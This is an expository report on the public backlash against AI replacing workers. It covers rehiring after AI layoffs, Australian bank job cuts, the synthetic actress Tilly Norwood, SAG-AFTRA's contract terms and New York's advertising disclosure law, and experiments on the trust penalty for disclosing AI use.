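Reports of companies rehiring after AI cuts often conflate different events. Information Age wrote that Klarna had rehired some of its customer service staff and that IBM had rehired staff after replacing much of its human resources division. But Klarna said it had taken on new freelancers, and IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources and that the company had spent the savings on programmers and salespeople. Of these companies, only the Commonwealth Bank offered the same people the same jobs, and it did so before the redundancies had taken full effect.

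Two firms that sell workforce software have published broader figures. Orgvue surveyed business leaders in 2025 and found that 39 per cent had made staff redundant because of AI. Of those, 55 per cent, or about one in five of all the leaders surveyed, thought they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. Regret doesn't always lead to rehiring, though, and an executive who regrets dismissing the wrong people may hire different ones. Visier examined the records of 142 companies with 2.4 million employees and found that about 5 per cent of laid-off workers later returned to the same employer. Its figure covers layoffs of every kind, so it can't show whether AI cuts are more likely to be undone, but it suggests that employers don't usually rehire the people they lay off.

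Retreats can be explained without moral outrage, because many AI projects disappointed the companies that paid for them. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, in which 25 per cent of AI projects had delivered the promised return and 16 per cent had spread across the whole company. Almost two-thirds of the executives said fear of falling behind led them to invest before they understood the technology's value. The survey dates from spring 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. If companies retreat mostly because the software falls short, retreats should become rarer as it improves, but retreats caused by outrage should continue.

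### Who can withdraw a social license

Companies depend on informal acceptance, but their customers are often badly placed to withdraw it. Duolingo lost at most a few per cent of its expected users, even though they can delete the app in seconds. Moving a mortgage is much harder, and an Australian who wanted to punish the Commonwealth Bank for its cuts would struggle to find a better bank, because its rivals are cutting jobs too. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that ANZ shed 3,500 employees in the year to September while its profit rose by 23 per cent, and that Westpac planned to cut 250. The union estimates that more than 10,000 Australian banking jobs have gone in two years, many of them to AI or overseas.

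Staff can resign or stop cooperating. Klarna tried to win their goodwill by promising to put part of the savings from AI into faster pay rises, and Siemiatkowski said that employees were "just rallying" to use it. In a union survey of Commonwealth Bank workers reported by InvestorDaily, 72 per cent worried about their job security, mainly because of offshoring and AI, and more than half had considered leaving in the previous year. But a threat to resign does little to deter an employer that wants fewer employees. Klarna shrank mostly by not replacing people who left. Such a company risks losing the people it most needs, since they can most easily find work elsewhere.

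The union had more effect than anyone else in these cases, and it got its way through a tribunal. The case fits the idea of a social license only loosely, because the Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision when its legal permission was in doubt. The reversal was also cheap, since keeping all 45 jobs at an assumed A$100,000 each would cost A$4.5 million a year, or about 0.04 per cent of the bank's annual profit. To make its victory last, the union now wants safeguards against offshoring and AI-driven change in the bank's next enterprise agreement. Those would constrain the bank far more than keeping 45 jobs, because they would limit decisions it has not yet made.

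In late 2025 an Australian parliamentary committee also made AI a specific focus of its review of the four major banks for the first time, according to Medianet (2025), and a year later it summoned their chief executives to two days of hearings. Its chair, the Labor member Ed Husic, objected that the banks were cutting jobs while announcing healthy profits. The hearings can embarrass a chief executive, but they don't require a bank to keep its staff.

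National Australia Bank (NAB) kept to its plan to cut jobs despite criticism. In October 2026 it announced that it would cut up to 2,500 jobs in Australia by the middle of 2027 and spend the savings on technology, according to International Business Times' *National Australia Bank Announces 2,500 Job Cuts in Workforce Simplification Push* (2026). The phrase in the headline of Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026) covers more than AI, so NAB blamed AI less plainly than Klarna had. Husic called the cuts "frankly disturbing". NAB then accidentally sent more than 400 employees an automated email saying it had accepted their applications for voluntary redundancy, before their managers had spoken to them. It apologised for the email and postponed 1,500 of the layoffs from before Christmas to late January. Klarna also held its course, since it cited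 AI openly, took more ridicule than most companies, and kept expanding what the software did.

Husic has suggested that directors may eventually bear the cost personally. He wondered whether their liability insurance will cover boards that adopt AI without thinking through the consequences, and said such cases were already happening in the United States. If insurers began to exclude those decisions, directors would have a reason to be cautious that angry customers have not given them.

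## Synthetic performers: the AI actress Tilly Norwood, union contracts and New York's advertising label

Unlike Duolingo's contractors, who had nobody to bargain for them when the company announced its plans, Hollywood's actors had a union that negotiates with the major studios as a group, lobbies legislatures and takes disputes to arbitration. When the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood caused an outcry in 2025, some of the actors' objections became binding rules, while others led to little more than statements of principle.

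Tilly Norwood is a synthetic performer, a computer-generated figure that looks like a human performer but not like any identifiable person. Eline Van der Velden, an actor, comedian and producer, introduced the character in July 2025. Her studio, Particle6, had worked on 2,000 versions of it, according to The Washington Times (2026). Her AI company, Xicoia, planned to manage and make money from more than 40 such characters. Comics Beat quotes her prediction that the next cultural icons would be "stars who never tire, never age, and can interact with their fans." She also spoke of making Norwood the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman.

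In September Van der Velden presented Norwood at the Zurich Summit and said she would name the character's talent agency within a few months. The A.V. Club's *SAG-AFTRA says AI "actor" Tilly Norwood is nothing of the sort* suggested that the announcement might be a publicity stunt. Northeastern University reports that actors including Emily Blunt, Whoopi Goldberg and Melissa Barrera quickly voiced anger. On 30 September the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, condemned "the replacement of human performers by synthetics", and within two days, according to TheWrap, the Canadian and British actors' unions had joined it.

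Norwood had not replaced anybody yet. It had appeared only in social media clips, speaking to the camera, and Michigan Public (2025) noted that nobody knew whether it could play a scene with other actors. Talk of an agent for Norwood was enough to cause outrage, which fits the prediction from research on taboo trade-offs that a mere proposal can do so. But the angriest people were actors, who would have to compete with Norwood for work. There is no comparable record of how ordinary filmgoers, whose work was not at stake, felt.

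### Stolen work, lost work and human art

SAG-AFTRA's statement makes several objections that call for different remedies. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of 'AI Actors' Like Tilly Norwood* quotes the union's complaints about "using stolen performances to put actors out of work" and the devaluing of human artistry.

The word "stolen" refers to training. According to SAG-AFTRA (2025), the program behind Norwood was trained on the work of countless professional performers "without permission or compensation." This objection is about property, and it would stand even if Norwood never took a role from anyone. Licensing the work and paying for it would settle the objection, at least with the performers who agreed to the terms.

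The objection about lost work concerns harm, and people make it to layoffs of any kind. It was especially pressing in Hollywood. Duke University reports that Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and that production jobs fell by over 35 per cent between October 2022 and February 2026. For most of that period, AI video was too crude to explain much of the fall, but actors who were already short of work had good reason to fear a new competitor.

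Only the remaining objection has the form of a sacred value. The union holds that creativity "is, and should remain, human-centered", and it complained that Norwood has no emotion and no life experience to draw on. A licence or compensation fund would not resolve that objection. Better software might satisfy viewers who care only about what appears on the screen, once a synthetic face can convincingly show grief, but it would not satisfy those who think acting means a person drawing on their own life for the benefit of others.

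The union also said that audiences aren't interested in computer-generated content without human experience behind it. This seems to conflict with the fear for jobs, since producers would have little reason to cast performers audiences don't want to watch. Both claims can be true if the jobs at risk are ones where viewers don't notice the difference, such as crowd scenes, catalogue photographs and short online advertisements. Many actors rely on this work to help pay the rent.

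Van der Velden replied on Instagram that Norwood was "not a replacement for a human being, but a creative work", and represented "experimentation, not substitution." Fortune (2025) reports that she turned off comments on the post. She also asked people to judge AI characters as a genre of their own instead of comparing them with human actors. If people do settle new cases by analogy, as Fiske and Tetlock argue, this was a sensible request, since people don't generally think cartoon characters take jobs from human actors. But her own comparison with Johansson had invited people to compare Norwood with human actors. In December, she told Good Morning America that taking actors' jobs was "absolutely not my plan."

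By July 2026, Norwood's creator was arguing that the AI actress created jobs. CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs* reports that she had expanded her small team sixfold since turning to AI, and that the new staff included actors. Particle6 had also announced a feature film, *Misaligned*, with Norwood in the lead. Growth at one small studio is weak evidence about employment elsewhere, which depends on whether productions that use synthetic performers hire fewer people than they otherwise would have. Her argument also addresses only the objection about lost work. The film's plot takes up the complaint about training. In the synopsis quoted by Hola, Norwood becomes ashamed that "her very being has been built on the whole of humanity."

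### What the unions won in 2023

SAG-AFTRA responded to Norwood by reminding producers that its contract already required them to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer. The union had won that requirement in 2023 after a 118-day strike.

The 2023 contract treats digital replicas, which reproduce the voice or likeness of a particular actor, differently from invented performers. According to SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), a studio that makes a replica with an actor it has hired must give 48 hours' notice beforehand and obtain clear consent. To use the replica in ways that go beyond what the actor performed, the studio needs consent again, based on a reasonably specific description of the use. It must also generally pay the actor for the days the same scenes would have taken in person.

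A synthetic performer, by contrast, must give the clear impression of being a real actor without being recognisable as any particular one. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) explains that a digital character with a live actor's voice falls outside the category. A studio that wanted to use a synthetic performer in a human role had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any." The words "if any" left room for the studio to pay nothing. If the studio broke the rule, an arbitrator could award money but could not stop the film.

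Actors therefore got strong protection where an individual could say that a studio had copied her, and weak protection elsewhere. Under one clause, a studio that types an actor's name into an image generator to obtain a feature such as her nose needs her consent if the nose in the result is recognisable. If the generator has learned from ten thousand actors and the resulting face resembles none of them, no individual actor has a claim. The contract promised only regular meetings about payment, again "if any", for training.

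Writers had won AI terms in their own 2023 contract. Under it, AI cannot count as a writer, a studio cannot force writers to use AI, and a studio must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material. These terms address replacement more directly, because they stop a studio from treating an AI draft as the original work and hiring a person at lower pay to polish it.

### A fee for synthetic performers in advertisements

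The actors' union first obtained a fee for synthetic performers in its commercials contract, which covers the advertisers and agencies that have signed it. The contract took effect on 1 April 2025, three months before Norwood appeared. According to SAG-AFTRA's (2025) summary, a producer may not use a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy." A producer who does must pay the amount a human would have earned in the role to the benefit funds, which provide actors' pensions and health insurance.

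Producers must also pay for permitted uses. If at least one human actor appears on camera with the synthetic performer, the producer owes the benefit funds 1.5 session fees (a session fee is an actor's minimum pay for a filming session), plus the usual benefit contributions and the fees for showing the advertisement. With the contract's standard contribution rate of 23.5 per cent, the synthetic performer costs about 1.85 session fees, compared with about 1.24 for a human on minimum pay. The $10,000 charge for streaming an advertisement for a year is the same for both. A synthetic performer can still be cheaper overall, because the producer saves on travel, wardrobe and overtime, and a well-known actor earns much more than the minimum. But the required payment removes most of the saving from replacing the lowest-paid actors.

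The contract sets no fixed fee for an advertisement with no human actor on camera. The producer must bargain in good faith over a contribution, so the contract is least definite when synthetic performers replace all the actors on camera. Oddly, the payment for a forbidden use is not clearly larger than the fee for a permitted one, unless an arbitrator orders the producer to pay both.

The ban on using synthetic performers to save money closely resembles a taboo trade-off, because a producer may still replace an actor for artistic reasons. A participant in the study by Mun and colleagues made the same distinction, accepting an AI teacher unless the purpose was to save money. However, a union that cared only about wages would want the same clause, since unions have long tried to stop employers from undercutting their members with cheaper labour.

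The fee is harder to reconcile with a sacred value, one that people refuse to trade for money. If union members saw human performance that way, they should have been outraged when SAG-AFTRA accepted 1.5 session fees for replacing it. Instead, the union advertised the deal as one that would "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers." Members may have understood the fee as a deterrent, like a littering fine, which does not sell the right to litter. Or most of them may have cared mainly about work and income.

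### The 2026 contract and the "Tilly tax"

The contract for film, television and streaming came up for renewal a few months after the outcry. Talks began on 9 February 2026 and ended on 2 May, with a six-week break, according to *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026) by AMPTP, the association that bargains for the studios. People in the industry expected the union to propose a "Tilly tax", which would require any production using a synthetic performer to pay into a fund what it would have paid an actor for the role.

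The union did not get this payment. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* cites two studio sources who called it a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios have long resisted writing terms for technology before anyone has used it, and that reluctance helped cause the 2023 strike.

Instead, the union obtained a test and a procedure. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the studios accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and say they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The comparison includes digital replicas, so a studio that wants to use a synthetic performer so as not to endanger an actor must explain why it could not use a digital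 replica and pay the actor for it. The studio must also give notice and bargain on a strict schedule. If it breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages that may exceed what the actor would have earned.

The contract does not define "significant additional value", so a studio could argue that a cheaper film is more valuable. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, says producers might, for example, cite physically impossible stunts or characters who are themselves synthetic. *Misaligned* would easily fit the second example, because Norwood plays an AI.

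Crabtree-Ireland expects notice, bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and says that uncertainty "is itself a deterrent." How well it deters compared with a tax depends on the production. Suppose an actor would cost $100,000 and the synthetic performer almost nothing. A tax equal to the actor's pay would remove the whole saving. Under the 2026 terms, if a month's delay costs the production $60,000 and there is a one-in-four chance of losing $200,000 in arbitration, the expected cost is $60,000 plus $50,000, or $110,000, so hiring the actor is cheaper. But a studio that raises the matter while the script is still in development loses nothing by the delay. Its expected cost falls to $50,000, and the synthetic performer is cheaper.

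The objection about training led to the least protection. A studio that licenses its films to an outside company to train a public AI system must now tell the union and, if asked, discuss the licence, including any payment to actors. The Writers Guild of America (2026) won much the same clause for scripts and otherwise kept its 2023 protections. Neither clause binds a company that trains on films without a licence, as SAG-AFTRA had accused Norwood's makers of doing.

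The contracts' wording reflects the idea that acting is human. The 2026 contract shortens "synthetic performer" to "Synthetic", and the commercials contract states that "performer" has only ever meant a human being. Outside the contracts, *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (Sky News, 2026) reports that a synthetic actor is ineligible for an Oscar and that screenplays must be "human-authored". These rules matter to people who hold acting sacred and cost the studios almost nothing, which may be why nobody fought over them.

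SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that members ratified the contract on 4 June with 91.42 per cent of the vote. Turnout was about 19 per cent, according to Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026), so roughly one eligible member in six voted in favour. Dalton adds that a walkout never seemed likely. Eight months after the outcry, very few members were angry enough about synthetic performers to vote against a contract that permitted them. But the contract also covered pay and pensions, and rejecting it would have risked another strike.

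### Copies of real actors

The 2026 contract did more to protect actors whom studios copy. A copy made from ordinary footage, without scanning the actor, now counts as a replica. From July 2027 a studio will need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language, and during a strike it may not use a replica for work the actor could have refused.

British actors have also focused on digital copying. In a December 2025 ballot to gauge support for industrial action, members of the actors' union Equity voted overwhelmingly to refuse digital scanning. Equity has since published an open letter asking the British government "to combat unauthorised and malicious" digital replicas. Its signatories include Cate Blanchett and Kate Winslet (Global News, *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and more sign open letter against AI deepfakes*).

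The letter is about people's control over their own faces and voices, not AI actors in general. A signatory could consistently license her replica for a fee and have no objection to Norwood. Someone who thinks all acting must be human, though, should object even to a replica made with the actor's consent. Few actors seem to hold this stricter view, since their unions keep negotiating terms for replicas.

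### New York's advertising law

New York's legislature passed its law on synthetic performers a few weeks before Norwood's introduction and more than three months before the outcry, so the bill was not a response to her. Senator Michael Gianaris introduced it, as S.8420-A in its final form, on 9 June 2025, and an earlier version dates from the 2023–24 session, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8420A* (2025). The Senate passed it on 13 June and the Assembly on 17 June (Plural Policy, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 11 December, after the outcry, which may have made signing more attractive. The law probably came from the union, which had been working on the subject for years. In a statement published in the New York State Assembly's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News*, a union official refers to "our Synthetic advertising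 law."

The law, in force since 9 June 2026, amends section 396-b of the state's General Business Law. Its first subdivision defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset created, reproduced or modified "using generative artificial intelligence or a software algorithm". The asset must be intended to give the impression of a visual or audiovisual performance by a human who is not recognisable as any real person. The second subdivision is an older rule against false statements in advertising.

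The main duty is in the third. Anyone who deals in a product or service and produces or creates an advertisement for it must "conspicuously disclose" that a synthetic performer appears in it, if they actually know that one does. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) notes that the duty applies even if the advertisement misleads nobody. The original bill also counted the knowledge of an advertiser's agents and employees, but the final text mentions only the advertiser. This creates a perverse incentive, because a company that asks its agency no questions may avoid the knowledge that triggers the duty, which careful records of how its images were made would give it. Croke Fairchild still advises clients to keep the records, because deliberate ignorance would look bad in court.

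The remaining subdivisions set limits. The fourth exempts advertisements for films, television programmes, video games and similar works if they use the synthetic performer in a way consistent with its use in the work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* notes that the text does not address a film that makes clear a character is artificial but has a trailer that does not. The fifth preserves people's existing rights over their own likenesses, and the sixth leaves federal protections for online platforms unchanged. The seventh exempts audio advertisements and those that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. Croke Fairchild doubts that this covers software that also reshapes the performer's lips to match. The eighth exempts newspapers, broadcasters, billboards and other media that only carry the advertisement. An earlier draft would have protected them only if they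 dealt with an unlawful advertisement within five days of a written notice.

The table applies these rules to some typical advertisements.

| What appears in the advertisement | Label needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lifelike invented model wearing a coat in an online shop | Yes | It imitates a human performance by no identifiable person |
| An AI replica of a recognisable actor | No | Laws on likeness and consent apply instead |
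| An AI-written headline or AI-made landscape | No | Neither is a performer |
| An AI voice in a radio spot | No | The law exempts audio advertisements |
| An AI-made hand modelling a watch | Unclear | The law does not mention parts of a person |
| A lifelike figure made with ordinary film graphics | Probably | "Software algorithm" is broader than AI, but no court has interpreted it |

Lawyers who advise advertisers read the law differently. In *AI Actors, Real Penalties*, ArentFox Schiff says the duty to label could fall on advertising agencies and advises businesses to assume the law covers any advertisement New Yorkers can see. Croke Fairchild thinks the brand is mainly responsible and that it is unclear whether the law reaches beyond the state. The law does not define "conspicuously" or prescribe any wording for the label. Mon (2026), in *NY "Synthetic Performer" Law Goes into Effect*,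 found that many companies planned to be cautious and label even crowd extras and disembodied hands.

The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but the law does not say what counts as one violation. A company that runs 200 unlabelled advertisements in one campaign might owe $1,000 if the campaign counts as a single violation, or $996,000 if each advertisement counts separately. The law names no enforcer, though lawyers expect the state's Attorney General to enforce it. It gives private citizens no right to sue, so an actor who loses a job to an unlabelled synthetic model cannot take the advertiser to court under it. When Croke Fairchild reviewed the law on 31 August 2026, it knew of no guidance from the Attorney General and no major litigation over the law. The first major case may be a challenge to the law itself. On the day Hochul signed the bill, the White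 House issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in *New York Enacts 'Synthetic Performer' Disclosure Law for Advertisements*, Cooley expects that private parties may argue that the label violates the First Amendment.

Europe's rule is broader than New York's, while California has so far legislated more on copies of actors than on invented ones. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires makers of AI systems to mark generated content so that software can detect it, and publishers of deepfakes to disclose them. The Act defines deepfakes by reference to existing persons, places or events, so an invented face in front of an invented building may need only the hidden mark, while New York would require a visible label. In California, a 2024 law, AB 2602, voids contract clauses that let a studio use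 a performer's AI replica in place of in-person work, unless a lawyer or union represented the performer, as PYMNTS's *An AI With No Body Just Landed a Movie Deal* explains. A bill closer to New York's law, SB 1050, was still heading for an Assembly vote in the summer of 2026. It would drop New York's condition of actual knowledge and allow private lawsuits, but would cover only advertisements that feature a synthetic performer prominently.

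### Does a label answer the actors' complaint?

The New York law allows an advertiser to dismiss every model it employs and fill its catalogue with synthetic performers, as long as it labels them. The state's form for reporting mass layoffs similarly includes a question about AI but does not restrict its use. The first fine for an unlabelled synthetic performer is $1,000, while an advertiser bound by the union's contract would pay $10,000 to stream one actor's work for a year, so the law would do little to make replacement expensive.

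A label does nothing about training. It helps with lost work only if viewers avoid labelled advertisements or think less of the brands behind them, which researchers have studied in experiments on disclosing AI use. The union's support for the law is consistent with its claim that audiences don't want computer-generated performers, since advertisers who must disclose them would then prefer people. The advertising industry expected the label to be a burden. The 4As, the trade association of American advertising agencies, objected in *NY Legislature Passes the Nation's First Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill* that a parallel bill would create uncertainty for brands and agencies.

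The label is most useful to viewers who believe that performance should be human. At least in New York, they can now tell which companies use synthetic performers and avoid them. It is less useful to actors who share that belief, because they want the practice stopped, not just disclosed.

New York decided that a label was not enough for a closely related practice. On the day she signed the advertising law, Hochul signed another on digital replicas of dead performers. Previously, a producer could cast a dead star's replica in a fictional role without the heirs' consent if the credits carried a conspicuous disclaimer. The new law removes this option and requires consent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The difference between the two laws probably has less to do with how wrong each practice seems than with who could give consent. A producer can ask a dead star's heirs, but no one can give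 or refuse consent on behalf of all the actors who might have played an invented character.

New York's two laws also mostly don't cover the film work that first alarmed actors. A film may use invented performers without a label, and so may its trailer if it uses them in a way consistent with the film. The union's contract covers that work, but only for companies that have signed it.

### Studios and AI companies

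Hollywood is adopting AI despite the outcry. In July, AFP's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) reported that the industry was forming partnerships with AI start-ups and using the technology in productions "more and more openly." People tend to hide trade-offs that they expect to cause outrage, as Fiske and Tetlock observed of officials, so studios that announce such deals presumably expect to survive the reaction.

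A partnership with an AI company doesn't have to replace actors, however. Software can clean up sound, paint backgrounds and plan shots, and the union that represents film crews has accepted AI as a tool for its members as long as they don't lose jobs to it. In surveys, the public makes the same distinction between assistance and replacement. The studios argued against the Tilly tax on the grounds that they were not yet using synthetic performers. If this was true in the spring of 2026, the partnerships were largely for purposes other than the replacement that angered actors.

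The studios' reasons for holding back from synthetic performers are less clear. They may have feared the actors' reaction, or the software may not have been good enough to carry a film. The new contract took effect on 1 July 2026 and runs for four years, during which AI video will probably improve a lot. If studios still cast people in ordinary roles once they can generate a convincing lead for much less money, the contract or the fear of outrage will be part of the reason. *Misaligned*, which has no release date, is a poor test of this because its audience will come to see an AI play an AI.

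## Experiments on what happens when people admit using AI

New York's advertising law requires companies to disclose that a performer is synthetic, and the actors' union hopes they will suffer a disclosure penalty, a loss of trust or business that follows from admitting AI use. Researchers have found this penalty in most of the settings they have tested, though they have studied individuals such as professors and office workers more than advertisers. Many of the people penalized had used AI to help with their own work and had not replaced anyone, so the penalty is not necessarily a reaction to replacement.

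### How much trust an admission costs

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, professors at the University of Arizona's business school, ran thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), they report that people and organisations that disclosed using AI consistently earned less trust than those that did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three examples. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 per cent less. These percentages describe ratings, so a 20 per cent fall, such as from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale, does not mean that a fifth of the clients left.

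The basic experiment compares people who are told about AI use with a control group that hears nothing about it. In the same researchers' follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), 94 people imagined working for a warehouse company and read a notice in which the managing director dismissed one of their co-workers. Half saw that ChatGPT had drafted the notice, and the other half saw only a spinning loading wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a fall of 15 per cent. Both groups read about the same dismissal, so anger at the dismissal itself can't explain the gap. However, the sample was small, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a hundred.

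People who hear nothing about AI will mostly assume that a person wrote the notice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning about the AI from any effect of the director's honesty in mentioning it. In the original series, the penalty persisted whether or not people already knew that AI was involved, so the admission itself seems to do some damage. The penalty also persisted whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so an advertiser in New York probably can't avoid it by explaining that the law requires the label.

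Schilke and Reimann also tested gentler disclosures. Trust still fell when participants read that the person had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the AI's output. Calling AI "just a tool" does not help either, according to their EGADE Business School article *I Use AI at Work*. In a pre-registered experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a similar penalty both for messages written entirely by AI and for messages written with its help.

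This is surprising because, in the surveys of occupations, Americans overwhelmingly accepted AI that assists workers. Evidently people can approve of AI assistance in general and still think less of a professor who uses it. It is also surprising that gentler wording didn't help, because in research on taboo trade-offs, describing the same choice differently often reduces the outrage.

Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance after running the work through an AI detector. Schilke calls this "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned." In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), he and Reimann conclude that disclosing AI use may still be the better policy. That depends on how likely other people are to discover it.

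### Workers who turned down good advice

Workers care about disclosure even before anyone has judged them. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), David Almog of Northwestern University describes a field experiment in which he hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After each choice, they saw the recommendation of an AI system that was right 85 per cent of the time, and they could switch to it if it differed from their own.

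The job paid $10. Workers knew that a human resources specialist would review their results, and that 30 per cent of them would get an offer to do the task again for $20. The specialist saw how accurate each worker had been and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist would judge only how accurately they were likely to do the same task with the same AI next time, so they had no good reason to avoid its help.

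Workers nevertheless used the AI less when the specialist could see it. They switched to its answer 26.2 per cent of the time, compared with 30.5 per cent when their reliance was private, and their final accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. Over 50 images, that is about two fewer switches and a little over one extra mistake. Workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate.

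Almog's model shows how a worker who expects a penalty could rationally turn down good advice. Someone who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever her confidence in her own answer is lower than her confidence in the AI's, so with an 85 per cent accurate AI she should switch whenever she is less than 85 per cent sure. If an evaluator holds each switch against her, the cutoff falls by the size of the penalty, measured in accuracy:

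cutoff = AI's accuracy − penalty per switch.

To estimate the penalty, he asked the rehired workers whose reliance had been visible to rate 20 other returning workers, and paid them partly according to how accurate their eventual partner was. Even so, they lowered their ratings slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer. One switch therefore counted about a third as much as a mistake, which would lower the confidence below which a worker would switch from 85 to about 52 per cent. A worker who was 70 per cent sure of her answer would keep it, lowering her expected accuracy on that image by 15 percentage points.

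By that estimate, the workers in the first job overreacted. Switching two fewer times would have spared them a penalty worth about two-thirds of a mistake, but they made more than one extra mistake. They may have expected the specialist to be harsher than their fellow workers were.

Workers avoided the AI just as much even when they learned that Almog had told the specialist about their strong record on the platform. They seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. Almog let workers choose one quality for him to praise in public feedback, and the share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled when the feedback was also going to mention their AI use. The university's ethics committee feared that mentioning AI use could harm the workers, so Almog asked whether they objected. About 30 per cent did, and he left it out of everyone's feedback.

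In this experiment, the employer supplied the AI, the workers kept their jobs, and the evaluators wanted accurate answers, so no one had an obvious reason to resent AI for replacing a person. Workers still expected others to look down on them for using it, and when they became evaluators, they looked down on workers who used it.

### Getting the same result with less work

Several studies attribute the harsher judgments to perceived effort. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* compared judgments of people who did a task with AI and people who did it without, in four studies with 1,219 participants in three countries. Participants thought AI users had worse moral character, were less attractive cooperation partners and deserved their results less. Differences in perceived effort accounted for all of these effects.

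Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would pay to act on such judgments. Workers counted emojis in five pictures and earned £0.20 for each correct count. The researchers allowed some of them to get the answer from a language model. A separate group of 491 people, representative of the British population, then received £0.40 each and could spend it to destroy the workers' bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed five pence and brought the spender nothing.

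| Tasks for which the worker used AI | Average share of bonus destroyed, when AI use was visible | Average share destroyed, when the worker reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Every worker whose bonus was at stake had a perfect score, so participants were not punishing mistakes. Participants also destroyed about 10 per cent of the bonuses of workers who had no access to AI, which is the baseline level of spite in the experiment. The amount they destroyed for full reliance on AI varied widely around the average, with a median of 20 per cent. Punishment was also cheap. Destroying 36 pence cost about 7 pence, and because only one of each participant's 13 decisions took effect, the expected cost was about half a penny.

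Workers who truthfully reported heavy AI use fared slightly better than workers whose heavy use was visible to participants. But workers who reported no use fared slightly worse than those whose non-use was visible, apparently because some participants did not believe them. When AI is available, people who do all the work themselves may therefore have trouble proving it.

Atlassian, which sells workplace software, ran a similar comparison between 30 March and 7 April 2026. Atlassian reported that 961 American knowledge workers read the same email from an imaginary colleague summarising a business proposal, with or without a note that AI had helped. Those who saw the note rated the colleague ten times lazier and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. The laziness ratio may exaggerate the effect, because even a small difference produces a large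 ratio if hardly anyone thought the colleague lazy without the note. The fall in recommendations is large and easier to interpret.

When the colleague's note said that using AI had saved time, 43 per cent of participants would recommend them, compared with 51 per cent when it said AI had helped the team and the client. Either a dislike of AI used for private gain or a desire for signs of effort could explain the difference. Both colleagues still did much worse than one who never mentioned AI.

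### Four explanations for the penalty

The penalty for admitting AI use could come from a taboo on replacing people, an impression that the user is lazy, doubts about the quality of the work, or surprise that it wasn't done in the usual way. These explanations suggest different remedies. Proof of good work, for example, would address doubts about quality but wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the lack of effort.

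Only some of the experiments can separate doubts about the quality of the work from judgments of the person who used AI. Niszczota and Grützner rule out doubts about quality by including only workers with perfect scores. Atlassian's participants all judged the same email, which reduces such doubts but doesn't remove them, since a reader may look harder for errors after seeing a note that AI was used. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment by Rae in which an AI label didn't change how much readers trusted the quality of a text, but made them see its author as less qualified and less hard-working. In these cases people were judging the author more than the text.

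Quality does matter when people have to rely on the result. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that people preferred AI advice in 27 per cent of moral dilemmas at first, in 47 per cent after its quality had become evident, and in 53.7 per cent when they did not know its source. Doubts about quality would then account for 20 of the 26.7 points between the first and last figures, or three-quarters, and dislike of the source for the rest. The advice came directly from the AI, so there was no human user to judge as lazy.

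Schilke and Reimann favour breached expectations as the explanation, arguing that people lose trust in someone whose behaviour no longer looks legitimate, meaning proper by the usual standards of the job. In a follow-up, they asked 130 people whether they would be concerned if an acquaintance in human resources used ChatGPT to choose which job applicants to shortlist. Seventy-six said yes, explaining that it was not common practice, that she was not doing her job properly, or that it was insincere. These answers support the explanation less than they seem to, because the researchers had already defined legitimacy in the questions as common practice, doing one's job properly and sincerity.

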